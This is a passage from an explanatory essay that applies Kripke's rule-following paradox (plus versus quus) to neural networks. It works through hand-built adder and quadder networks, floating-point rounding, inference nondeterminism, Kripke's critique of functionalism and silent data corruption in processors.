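# Kripke's rule-following paradox and what fixes which function a neural network computes

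## What is the puzzle about plus and quus?

The rule-following paradox is an argument in the philosophy of language that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means one thing rather than another by a word. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, published it in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a short book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. In section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein had written that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any course of action can be made to fit the rule on some reading of it. Kripke developed this remark into an argument with a worked example from arithmetic. He presented it only as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and philosophers who doubt that Wittgenstein would have endorsed it credit it to "Kripkenstein".

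Arithmetic gives the clearest example, but Verheggen stresses in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to every linguistic expression. A similar problem arises for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Like a child, a network learns to add from a finite number of sums.

### The argument

The argument depends on distinguishing a symbol from what it stands for. *Kripkenstein* (2009), a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, illustrates this with 23, XXIII and 10111, which stand for the same number in Arabic, Roman and binary notation. The line "10111 + 1 = 11000" is false if the writer uses base ten and true if she uses base two. The two writers mean different things by the marks, but the arithmetic is the same. Similarly, "+" is a mark, while addition is a function, which pairs each admissible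 input with exactly one output. The debate is about what makes "+" stand for addition, and nobody in it doubts that the function exists or what its values are.

Take a speaker who has never added a number of 57 or more. The figure is arbitrary. Every reader has handled larger numbers than that, but every reader has also handled only finitely many, so a number large enough to run the argument always exists. Someone now asks this speaker for 68 + 57. She works it out and answers 125. At this point Kripke brings in a "bizarre skeptic", who tells her that she should have answered 5. On his account she has used "+" all her life for a function called quus:

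x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus is a strange function, but it is as well defined as addition. The two functions agree on every sum she has ever done (20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50, for example), so her past answers fit both. If she meant quus by the plus sign in the past and wants to keep using it the same way, then 5 is the right answer to the new question and her answer of 125 is a mistake.

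The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is correct. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody thinks or says. In the metalinguistic sense, "125" is the right reply to "68 + 57 = ?" given that "+" stands for addition. The skeptic accepts that 125 is correct in the arithmetical sense and challenges only the metalinguistic one, so she can't answer him by redoing the sum.

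The puzzle remains even if quus is a silly example, because any finite record of cases fits infinitely many rivals like it. A quus-like rival is any function that agrees with the intended one on a given set of cases and differs from it on some case outside the set. Changing quus's threshold from 57 to 1,000, or its 5 to a 6, produces another rival.

Kripke admits that the skeptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But it involves no contradiction, and if it is false, something about the speaker must make it false. It can't be an earlier instruction about 68 and 57 in particular, because she never gave herself one. She intends to apply the same function as before, but the skeptic is asking which function that was. Sider's student handout, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the reasoning to two premises, from which the skeptic's conclusion follows. The first is that no fact about the speaker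 determines that she means addition and not quaddition (the longer name for quus). The second is that if no fact determines this, then it isn't true that she means addition and not quaddition.

The second premise is hard to deny. People could have used "+" for quus, much as they could have counted in base two, and something would have to distinguish those people from the ones who use it for plus. So nearly all the debate about Kripke is about the first premise. He defends it by elimination, going through the facts that might distinguish meaning plus from meaning quus and trying to show that each one fails to do so.

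Accepting the skeptic's conclusion has serious consequences. In an example from the Notre Dame slides, a student buys two textbooks, one for $68 and one for $57, and announces that she owes $5. This seems plainly false, but it is false only if she means plus by "+". If there is no fact about what she means, there is nothing for her to get wrong. The skeptic starts with what she meant yesterday because he needs today's words to hold the conversation. But once he has shown that no fact fixed her meaning yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what she means today. Kripke himself found this outcome intolerable.

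### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two demands on any reply. First, it must name the fact that makes plus, and not quus, the function she meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition, which requires the fact to determine the right output for every pair of inputs, including 125 for 57 and 68. Most philosophers accept this demand, which is already hard to meet because there are infinitely many pairs.

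Second, the reply must show why 125 is the justified answer. A fact that lets an observer predict that she will say "125" may not settle whether she should say it, because people can make predictable mistakes.

Philosophers disagree about how much the second demand requires. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, defends a modest reading, on which whatever gives a word its meaning must also settle which uses are correct. If "green" means green, for example, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. Colin McGinn had taken the demand to be that speakers stay faithful to what they earlier meant by a word. Boghossian replies that this would be no constraint at all, since any theory that assigned meanings at each moment, however crazy, would satisfy it. Others read the demand as stronger than Boghossian does. Martin Kusch takes Kripke to require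 a mental state that guides the speaker and that she can cite in her defence, and José Zalabardo takes him to require that she consciously engage with the facts that settle which uses are correct.

The modest reading is the useful one for machines. It requires a standard of correctness, meaning whatever settles which outputs are right and which are mistakes, but not confidence or conscious guidance. It is also hard to reject, because a sign with no correct and incorrect uses has no meaning.

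### Why another rule does not help

A reasonable objection is that nobody learns addition from a list of answers, and that the speaker learned a procedure instead. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a course handout, describes a version in which the speaker adds two numbers by making a heap of marbles for each, counting each heap, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. Following this procedure with 68 and 57 gives 125, which seems to rule out quus.

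The skeptic now asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps of which at least one held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. In the past she applied "count" only to heaps below a certain size, so she also quounted every heap she counted. She may insist that her counting was supposed to be independent of where the marbles came from. The skeptic then asks what she meant by "independent" and offers a similarly deviant reading of that word.

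The method taught in schools does not settle which function she means either. She writes the numbers in columns, adds the digits from the right and carries the one. But she has applied the word "carry" to only finitely many columns, so it has quus-like rivals of its own. The Notre Dame slides add that many people who mean addition by "+" could not state an algorithm for it, so such an algorithm is a poor candidate for what their meaning consists in.

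Philosophers call this a regress of interpretations. Each rule offered to fix the meaning of "+" consists of further signs, and those signs need a meaning before they can fix anything. Wittgenstein wrote that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Boghossian explains that the same problem arises when the rule is thought rather than spoken. The speaker might say that she gave herself the directions silently and that they are, in Kripke's phrase, "engraved on my mind as on a slate". But an engraving is still a set of marks, and a thought can direct her only if it has one content and not another, so the skeptic asks what gives it that content.

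The regress proves that an instruction can fix the meaning of "+" only if something else has already fixed the meaning of the instruction. It doesn't prove that nothing fixes the meaning of "+", but whatever stops the regress must work without anyone having to interpret it.

Kripke therefore considers other kinds of candidates and rejects them too. One is the speaker's dispositions, meaning what she would answer to sums nobody has put to her. He objects that these are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. He also rejects the idea that she is, or contains, a machine whose operations embody addition; the greater simplicity of the hypothesis that she means plus; a special inner experience of meaning plus; and a mental image that might single out addition. The last two candidates are a primitive state of meaning addition that nobody can explain in other terms, and her grasp of an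 abstract sense, an object outside both mind and world of the kind that the logician Gottlob Frege believed in. Kripke then concedes the skeptic's main point and defends everyday talk of meaning by basing it on agreement within a community.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The skeptic asks whether any fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. Because he challenges her to defend a claim about herself and she can't, readers may naturally conclude that she might be right and simply lacks proof. That conclusion treats his question as one about what she can know.

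The evidential question of how an observer could find out which rule someone is following is different from the constitutive question of what fact makes it true that she is following that rule and not a rival. A rash is evidence that a child has measles, but having measles consists in being infected. A doctor can lack evidence when the child is definitely infected, and a better test would then help. Kripke asks the constitutive question about meaning plus, and his skeptic replies that no fact makes it true that someone means plus rather than quus.

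Boghossian argues for this reading from what Kripke's skeptic concedes. The skeptic allows the speaker complete access to every fact about her past behaviour, her mental life and her body, and asks her to pick out the one that makes plus the function she meant. If she still fails, ignorance can't be the explanation. An argument that people cannot know what they mean would instead appeal to the limits of human memory and observation. *The meaning paradox* makes the same point about God, who could examine her whole mind and would find no such fact either.

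Some scholars still think knowledge has a role in the puzzle. Crispin Wright agrees that the problem is constitutive but thinks that an acceptable answer must explain how people can know their own meanings without inferring them from evidence. Hannah Ginsborg disputes that the problem is cleanly separate from ordinary skepticism about knowledge. But the argument needs no premise about what people can know, so the question of what determines meaning is distinct from the question of how people know it.

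The same concession separates Kripke's puzzle from the problem of induction, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume asked what justifies the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from past sunrises to tomorrow's. His observer doesn't yet know whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but by tomorrow evening she will. Further observation would not settle what Kripke's speaker meant. Even if she went on to answer a thousand large sums with their true totals, the skeptic could agree with her about everything that happened and still say that she meant quus and made a thousand mistakes, or that she meant a rival function with a higher threshold.

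Nelson Goodman had earlier devised an example that is easily confused with quus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to count as grue. Every emerald examined before t and found to be green is also grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses disagree about the colour of emeralds not examined before t. Goodman's riddle is why we may project "green" into the future and not "grue". His problem concerns prediction, and he takes for granted that we know what the words mean. Kripke used "grue" to question what a word means. In a passage that the abstract of *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) reproduces,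 he asks who is to say that he did not mean grue by "green" in the past, so that he should now apply "green" to the sky and not to the grass.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a calculation, done in layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and passes the totals through a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The multipliers, together with some constants added along the way, are called weights. A small network may have a few thousand weights, and a large language model has many billions. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is how many layers there are, how wide they are and which feeds into which. Training then sets the weights.

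Before a neural network can process text, a program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. In a network built for sums, "23+45=" might become six tokens, one for each digit and sign. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program takes the most probable one as the next character of the answer, doing this once for each digit of "68".

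Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network. Its weights start out random, as do its answers, and training adjusts the weights using examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with further batches of examples, often many thousands of times.

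A network with low loss on its training examples may only have memorised them. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on them afterwards. A network that does well on these held-out examples has done more than memorise the training examples.

### The puzzle restated for a network

Suppose an engineer trains a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 56. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 such sums, counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately. She trains the network on 2,600 of them and holds back the other 649. The network then answers all 649 correctly, and she reports that it has learned to add.

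The skeptic can reply that the held-out sums came from the same range as the training examples, with both numbers below 57, so a network that had learned quus would also have scored 649 out of 649. The test shows that the network didn't merely memorise its training examples, but it doesn't distinguish plus from quus. The loss can't distinguish them either. Imagine a second engineer who wants a network that computes quus. His training examples, for numbers up to 56, match the first engineer's line for line. If both start from the same random weights and present the examples in the same order, they end up with the same network, which she calls an adder and he calls a quadder.

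Running a network on "68+57=" takes little compute, but the output alone doesn't settle whether the network is an adder or a quadder. If the output is 5, someone who thinks the network is a quadder will count it as correct, while someone who thinks it is an adder will say that it breaks down on large numbers. If the output is 125, the second person will count it as correct, and the first will say that the quadder goes wrong from 57 upwards. They agree on what the network did but disagree about whether it did it correctly.

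Kripke's problem is about how anything comes to have correct and incorrect outputs. Boghossian points out that it doesn't depend on the ordinary sense of following a rule, which is something a person does on purpose. The puzzle therefore applies to a network even if the network doesn't understand arithmetic or intend anything. The skeptic lets us consult every fact about a speaker's mind and history. No one can do that for a person, but an engineer can come close for a network by copying every weight, keeping every training example and running the network again on any input it accepts.

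Kripke's two demands can also be put as questions about a neural network. What fact about its weights, its training, or the people who built and use it makes plus the function it computes, when quus fits every example it was given? And what makes 125 the right output for 68 + 57, whatever the network produces?

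## Do the weights already settle which function a network computes?

An obvious way to settle whether the two engineers have an adder or a quadder is to look inside the network they share. Kripke's speaker has never added 68 and 57, and nobody has a written record of what goes on inside her when she adds. A network's calculation is written down in its weights and architecture, so anyone who has them can work out what it outputs for 68 and 57. That output is a mathematical fact even if nobody ever works it out, just as two 100-digit numbers have a product before anyone multiplies them. On this view, the weights fully settle which function the network computes.

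Philosophers call this kind of reply deflationary because it treats a seemingly deep problem as an ordinary one. Much of it is correct. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that success on a finite set of examples cannot by itself show that a model has acquired the rule for further cases. The deflationist can agree, because the weights are an additional fact that settles what the network outputs even on sums that appeared in neither training nor testing.

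Together, these outputs make up the network's input-output map, which pairs each admissible input with its output. The map may be far too large to list. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them accepts more than 10^4,698 different full-length texts. The map includes an output for each of these texts, even though nobody could run the model on them all.

### What has to be given besides the weights

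The weights and architecture don't quite fix the map from inputs to outputs, because it also depends on the decoding rule. One such rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

The number format matters too. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round the results of many operations, and this rounding can make the total depend on the order of additions. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits. Then 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

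Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change what a language model writes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). In a 16-bit format, one model's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy didn't vary. The paper also shows how a small numerical difference can change a word. In one run, the most probable next word was "know", at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. In another, it was "have", at 46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%.

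Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the order in which parallel parts of the chip happen to do their additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, instead attributes it to changes in batch size. The server produces the same outputs every time if the whole batch of requests is the same. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the chip adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The company gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

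The deflationist therefore has to add the order of operations to her list of what must be given, and to specify what counts as the input. On an ordinary server, the output depends on the whole batch, including other users' requests, so there is a map from batches to outputs but no single map from prompts to outputs. Neither point refutes her, because the weights do settle the map once the architecture, number format, order of operations and decoding rule are given.

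### Two networks worked by hand

The deflationist can support her case with two networks small enough to check on paper. Both take two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to some maximum M, which is 100 in what follows. Each outputs a number directly and not a list of probabilities, so a suitable loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Network A has a single unit and outputs:

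x + y

Network B also uses the operation that replaces negative totals with zero. Engineers call it the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, so ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network B calculates:

s(x) = ReLU(x − 56) − ReLU(x − 57), and s(y) in the same way

u = s(x) + s(y)

t = u − ReLU(u − 1)

output = ReLU(x + y − 2M·t) + 5t

The function s is 0 for whole numbers up to 56 and 1 for larger ones. Up to 56, both of its ReLU terms are 0. At 57 the first term is 1 and the second is still 0. Above 57 both terms grow by 1 at each step, so their difference stays at 1. The value u therefore counts how many of the two inputs are 57 or more. The next line turns a count of 2 into 1, so t is 1 if at least one input is 57 or more, and 0 otherwise.

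When t is 0, the output is simply x + y. When t is 1, network B subtracts 200 from the sum. Two numbers up to 100 never add up to more than 200, so the ReLU gives 0 and the last term makes the output 5. Three sums show the steps:

| x and y | s(x) | s(y) | u | t | ReLU(x + y − 200t) | Output of B | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 60 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 63 |
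| 68 and 57 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 125 |

For numbers from 0 to 100, network A computes plus and network B computes quus. Both have zero loss on all 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57, so training either network further to reduce this loss on those pairs would not change its weights. (Which of the two networks training would tend to produce is a separate question.) But the networks disagree on all of the other 6,952 pairs, and an engineer can tell this from the weights without running them. Network A has two multipliers, both equal to 1. Network B, written out in full, needs about ten ReLU units in three layers, and its weights include the numbers 56, 57 and 200.

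Network B looks contrived, but engineers could build a similar network for any other computable rival. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives a general recipe, which starts with a circuit that computes the desired function and replaces each component with a small ReLU network that does the same job. The paper also points out that the finished network mirrors the circuit, so a reader can trace its steps.

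The example answers part of Kripke's puzzle for networks. The training examples are consistent with both plus and quus, but even before anyone enters 68 + 57, a fact about the network determines whether it will output 125 or 5.

It would still be hasty to say only that network B computes quus. For the inputs 150 and 150, which are above M, t is 1 and the network outputs ReLU(300 − 200) + 5, or 105, while plus gives 300 and quus gives 5. In general, when at least one number is 57 or more and the sum exceeds 200, network B outputs x + y − 195, which never equals the output of plus or quus.

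### When is rounding an error?

Suppose the engineer runs network A in the common 32-bit floating-point format and enters 16,777,216 and 1. The output is 16,777,216. This format keeps 24 binary digits of precision, so it can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above that. The true sum, 16,777,217, falls halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the usual rule for ties picks the lower one here. A program that counts by repeatedly adding 1 in this format never gets past 16,777,216.

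An output can be an error only by some standard. For most purposes it is right to call this one a rounding error, as most people would, but 16,777,216 is the correct output under IEEE-754, the standard that the chip's designers had to follow. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) explains that IEEE-754 requires a chip to give the result it would get by calculating with infinite precision and then rounding to the format. If a chip produced 16,777,218, its manufacturer would have a fault to fix, even though that answer is no further from the true sum.

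The function that adds two numbers and then rounds the total is a quus-like rival of plus. The two functions agree on every sum of whole numbers up to 16,777,216 and disagree on some larger sums. Network A's output for 16,777,216 + 1 is wrong if the standard is plus but correct if the standard is rounded addition. The map lists the same output either way, so calling it an error presupposes that plus is the standard.

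Engineers sometimes use rounding rather than treat it as a defect. A linear network has no ReLU or similar operation between its layers, so in exact arithmetic many layers are equivalent to a single layer. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) reports that floating-point rounding breaks this equivalence. The company searched for weights that exploit the rounding and found linear networks that could solve non-trivial problems. These networks would stop working without the rounding, whereas in an adder it is a nuisance. What the engineers wanted explains this difference better than anything in the chip.

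The deflationist could reply that network A computes rounded addition and makes no errors. That is consistent, but if the function a network ought to compute is always the one in its own map, no network ever makes an error. Network B would be flawless, and so would a network that outputs 7 for every sum. An engineer who reports that her network is 98% accurate is comparing its map with some other function, and something other than the map must determine which function that is.

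### What the symbols stand for

A map pairs symbols with symbols, and the weights do not say which numbers the symbols stand for. Consider a network that takes two tokens from a vocabulary of four and outputs one of the same four. Its complete map is small enough to print:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | α | β | γ | δ |
| **β** | β | γ | δ | α |
| **γ** | γ | δ | α | β |
| **δ** | δ | α | β | γ |

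If α, β, γ and δ stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, this is a table for addition modulo 4, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 4. For example, the entry for γ and δ is β, because 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves a remainder of 1.

If the same tokens instead stand for 1, 2, 4 and 3, the table becomes one for multiplication modulo 5. The entry for γ and δ is still β, but now because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The other entries also work out, because 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the remainders of 2^0, 2^1, 2^2 and 2^3 after division by 5, and multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents.

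Even if we assume that the network does addition modulo 4, we haven't settled what its tokens mean, because the table is still correct if β stands for 3 and δ for 1.

Even in real networks that use familiar digits, the token "3" stands for three because people use it that way. The list of numbers that the network receives for "3" need not have anything to do with three. The list is like the numeral 10111, which stands for one number in base two and another in base ten, except that no writer inside the network has chosen a base.

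Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, describes an imaginary brain cell with two inputs. The cell emits 50–100 millivolts when both inputs are above 50, 0–25 when both are below 25, and 25–50 in all other cases. If voltages above 50 count as 1 and lower ones as 0, the cell is an AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the dividing line is 25 instead, the same cell is an OR-gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Shagrir concludes that the cell implements both gates at once. Which gate explains what the cell does depends on what the cell represents. For example, if a high voltage on one input signals something brown and a high voltage on the other signals a cow, the AND-gate explains how the cell detects brown cows.

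An engineer could block Shagrir's example by specifying where one symbol ends and the next begins. This doesn't help with the four-token network, because its symbols stay the same under both readings and only what they stand for changes.

The same trick works on network A. Someone could read each of its inputs and outputs as 2 raised to the power of the number it usually stands for. Network A would still add, but because 2^x × 2^y = 2^(x + y), that person could use it to multiply. A slide rule works on this principle. Sliding one scale along the other adds two lengths, and the markings convert that sum into a product of numbers.

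But the skeptic can't turn network A into a quadder by relabelling. For inputs up to 100, network A has 201 different outputs, from 0 to 200, whereas network B has only 113, from 0 to 112. Giving each symbol a distinct new meaning doesn't change the number of different outputs, so no such relabelling turns one map into the other. The weights settle the pattern of the map, which many functions, but not all, share.

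### One finite map, infinitely many functions

Even if everyone agrees to read the digits in the usual way and ignores rounding, the map is finite, while addition has an answer for every pair of whole numbers. In the 32-bit format, network A can receive at most 2^64 pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. If the inputs are limited to whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 pairs.

Network A agrees with addition on all 10,201 of those pairs. This part of its map is called a restriction of addition, meaning addition with all other pairs removed. It is also a restriction of the function that gives x + y when both numbers are at most 100, and 5 otherwise. Replacing the 5 with any other number gives another function that fits, so there are infinitely many.

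This goes further than the version of the puzzle in which the skeptic relies on untested sums, because the skeptic can make the two functions differ only on inputs the network doesn't accept. An engineer could run all 10,201 sums and read every weight, and every output would still fit both functions.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses quus to introduce the problem of extending a function on lists to lists longer than any in the examples. For a network, the weights settle how the function extends from the training examples to the rest of the admissible inputs. The map has no entries beyond those inputs, so it can't settle how the function extends to all numbers.

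A natural objection is that network A is just the formula x + y, which also applies to larger numbers, so the same two weights would give larger sums on a chip that could represent more digits. This objection appeals to what the network would output on a better machine rather than what it does output. Whether this idealisation can single out addition is a question about dispositions.

Network B shows that extending a network's formula may not give the function its builder had in mind. Its builder wanted quus, and the network gives the quus answer for every pair of numbers up to 100. If the function it computes is whatever its formula gives for larger numbers, then 105 is the right output for 150 and 150, and network B never computed quus. If the function is the one he wanted, then network B computes quus but breaks down above 100. Both descriptions fit every output for inputs from 0 to 100.

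### Three questions about one output

Suppose a machine displays 5 when given 68 + 57. Someone who asks which function it computes might be asking any of three questions.

She may want to know which input-output map the network has. This is a mathematical question. Network A's weights give the output 125, and network B's give 5. The question has an answer provided that she has specified the number format, the order of operations and the decoding rule, although long calculations can make that answer hard to find.

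She may instead be asking which program the physical machine runs. If the file of weights contains network A but the machine displays 5, a damaged memory cell may be the cause. To say so, she must assume that the chip was supposed to be running network A. The file is an abstract object and doesn't by itself connect network A to this particular chip. The map from inputs to outputs doesn't fully determine the program either. One program might add x and y directly while another calculates (x − y) + 2y, and both give the same outputs in exact arithmetic.

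Or she may be asking which rule the output should be judged by, so that she can tell whether 5 is correct. Some writers use "rule" in a sense that leaves no room for this question. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) uses it to mean a mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs, such as adding up inputs and applying a ReLU. In that sense, networks A and B both operate by rules, and neither can break its own. This sense is useful for describing a mechanism, but it differs from Kripke's, in which a speaker who follows a rule for addition can still get a sum wrong.

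Barman and colleagues separate Kripke's question from older debates about whether neural networks represent the rules that linguists chose as targets. Kripke asks what determines the target. The two engineers could agree on every weight, confirm that the chip works properly and still disagree about whether the output 5 is correct. The weights give neither of them a reason to judge the output by one function rather than the other.

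## What makes a physical machine run one program and not another?

When a computer loaded with network A displays 5 for 68 + 57, an engineer will conclude that the hardware is faulty. Kripke argued that the computer's physical properties alone can't justify this conclusion, because they don't determine which program it is supposed to run.

Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays in a person's mental life, whatever it is made of. Hilary Putnam proposed a version in the 1960s in which mental processes are like software running on the brain. One adding machine may carry a 1 by turning a gear and another by sending an electric pulse, but both run the same program. Kripke first raised his objection in a long footnote in the 1982 book and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs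 it from a transcript of one of those lectures, in which Kripke spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein.

### Adding, multiplying and nultiplying

A functionalist has to say what kind of program a person runs when she multiplies in her head. Kripke objects to the obvious answer, a program that outputs the product of any two numbers, because a brain has limited memory. He says the right model for a brain is therefore a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. Some finite automata can add numbers of any length. Such a machine reads the two numbers column by column from the right and has to remember only whether to carry a 1, so two states are enough.

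No finite automaton can multiply arbitrarily long numbers in this way. Suppose a machine with 1,000 states has to square a 1 followed by 1,001 zeros. The answer is a 1 followed by 2,002 zeros. After the machine reads the column with the two 1s, every remaining column is blank, but it must still output 1,000 more zeros and then a 1. That takes 1,001 steps, and the machine has only 1,000 states, so it must start two of those steps in the same state. Since its input no longer changes, it keeps repeating what it did between those two points. It output only zeros there, so it outputs zeros forever and never produces the 1.

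The functionalist could instead compare the brain to a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. Kripke thinks this name is misleading, because a Turing machine is really an abstract program. Physical devices can run the program only imperfectly, because they run out of memory, sometimes make errors and eventually break. So no physical device outputs the product for every pair of numbers. The same problem applies to addition, because a real adding machine also wears out, even though two states are enough for addition in theory.

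Burgess illustrates the difficulty with a relative of quus that he calls nultiplication:

x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

He suggests that N should be a power of ten safely above the number of particles in the visible universe. Common estimates of that number have only about 80 digits, and encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with several hundred, so N has to be far larger. A number too long for any machine to store is large enough. Every product that any person or device ever works out will then fit both multiplication and nultiplication, so the functionalist has to explain why a device that seems to multiply isn't nultiplying.

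### Malfunctioning as what?

She might answer that the device would output the product of any two numbers if it never broke down or ran out of memory. Burgess considers Kripke's response the most important point in the lecture. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physicists stopped describing objects in those terms about four hundred years ago. "This device is malfunctioning" therefore doesn't describe a physical property of the device. At best, the longer phrase "this device is malfunctioning, considered as running program T" describes one. A device that outputs 0 for two numbers above N is malfunctioning if considered as a multiplier but working perfectly if considered as a nultiplier.

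Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the problem as a circle. An observer has to ignore a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but she can't tell which events are breakdowns unless she already knows the function. Framing the problem in terms of what we can know makes it sound evidential. Burgess's version is constitutive. If malfunction isn't a physical property, even complete physical knowledge of the machine wouldn't reveal it.

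Burgess adds that the answer also depends on how an observer matches the machine's physical states to the program's symbols, just as moving the dividing line between voltages turned an AND-gate into an OR-gate. For example, a circuit might use high and low voltages to add four-digit binary numbers, dropping any carry beyond the fourth digit. If a high voltage counts as 1, then 0011 and 0010 give 0101, so the circuit adds 3 and 2 to get 5. If a low voltage counts as 1, the same voltages represent 1100, 1101 and 1010, which are 12, 13 and 10. The circuit now appears to compute x + y + 1, since 12 + 13 + 1 is 26, and dropping the carry leaves 10. The relabelling has the same effect for every pair of inputs.

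Philosophers disagree about what makes one such reading correct. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that it depends on what the voltages represent. Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* responds that the relevant outside facts are causal, such as how a voltage at the device's sensors affects its behaviour, rather than facts about meaning. In a calculator, how the keys and screen are wired to the circuit would be one such causal fact.

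### Calculators and objects from the sky

A machine malfunctions only relative to a program. People rarely notice this because nearly every computing machine they use has a designer. A calculator's designers decided which voltage counts as 1 and intended the machine to add. If it displays 5 for 68 + 57, it isn't doing what they built it to do.

Kripke contrasts this with an object that "just fell from the sky" but happens to have the same circuits as a calculator. A physicist could predict everything it would do, including what it would display as it overheated. But without a designer, nothing would determine that it computes correctly when cool and malfunctions when hot. Kripke thinks the brain is in this position, since no human designed it, and most functionalists would not want to say that a god did.

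A calculator's designers can fix which function it is supposed to compute only if they mean addition by "add". Kripke's skeptic denies that anything makes it true that they mean plus rather than quus. If the skeptic is right, the designers have no standard of correctness to give the calculator. Someone who thinks people do mean addition can accept that designers fix the calculator's function, but she can't then use calculators to explain how people mean anything.

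A trained neural network has some things in common with the calculator and others with the object from the sky. Engineers chose its architecture, the numbers that stand for its tokens, the number format and the chip. These choices set a standard for running the weights faithfully. If a chip loaded with network A displays 5 for 68 + 57, the chip or its software has failed by that standard. But nobody wrote the rule that the weights embody. If the chip is loaded with network B and displays 5, it is working properly, and its specification doesn't settle whether network B should have given 125. (Whether training can take the place of a design is a separate question.)

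### A faulty core and a busy server

Processors sometimes give wrong results without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). A program was skipping files because it had calculated their size as zero. The engineers traced the problem to a single core, one of the many units in a processor that can each run a program. When they had this core calculate 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down to a whole number, it returned 0 instead of 156. For 1.1 to the power of 52, it correctly returned 142.

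The core consistently computed a quus-like rival of the intended function. A physicist could presumably find a difference between this core and a healthy one, but that difference would explain only why the two cores give different results, not why the 0 is the error. The 0 is an error because the manufacturer designed the core to follow a standard for arithmetic, so even if every core of that model had the same defect, they would all be faulty.

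Language models whose replies vary with the load on the server are a different case. When Thinking Machines got varying replies to one prompt, the chips had added numbers in different orders, but none had broken, and they had rounded each result as their specification required. Something had gone wrong relative to a user's expectation that identical prompts give identical replies, but not relative to the chips' specification.

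If an engineer changes the specification to require a fixed order of additions, a reply computed in any other order becomes a fault, even if it is word for word the same as a reply that was acceptable the day before. The chip and the weights can stay the same.

### Does a rock run every program?

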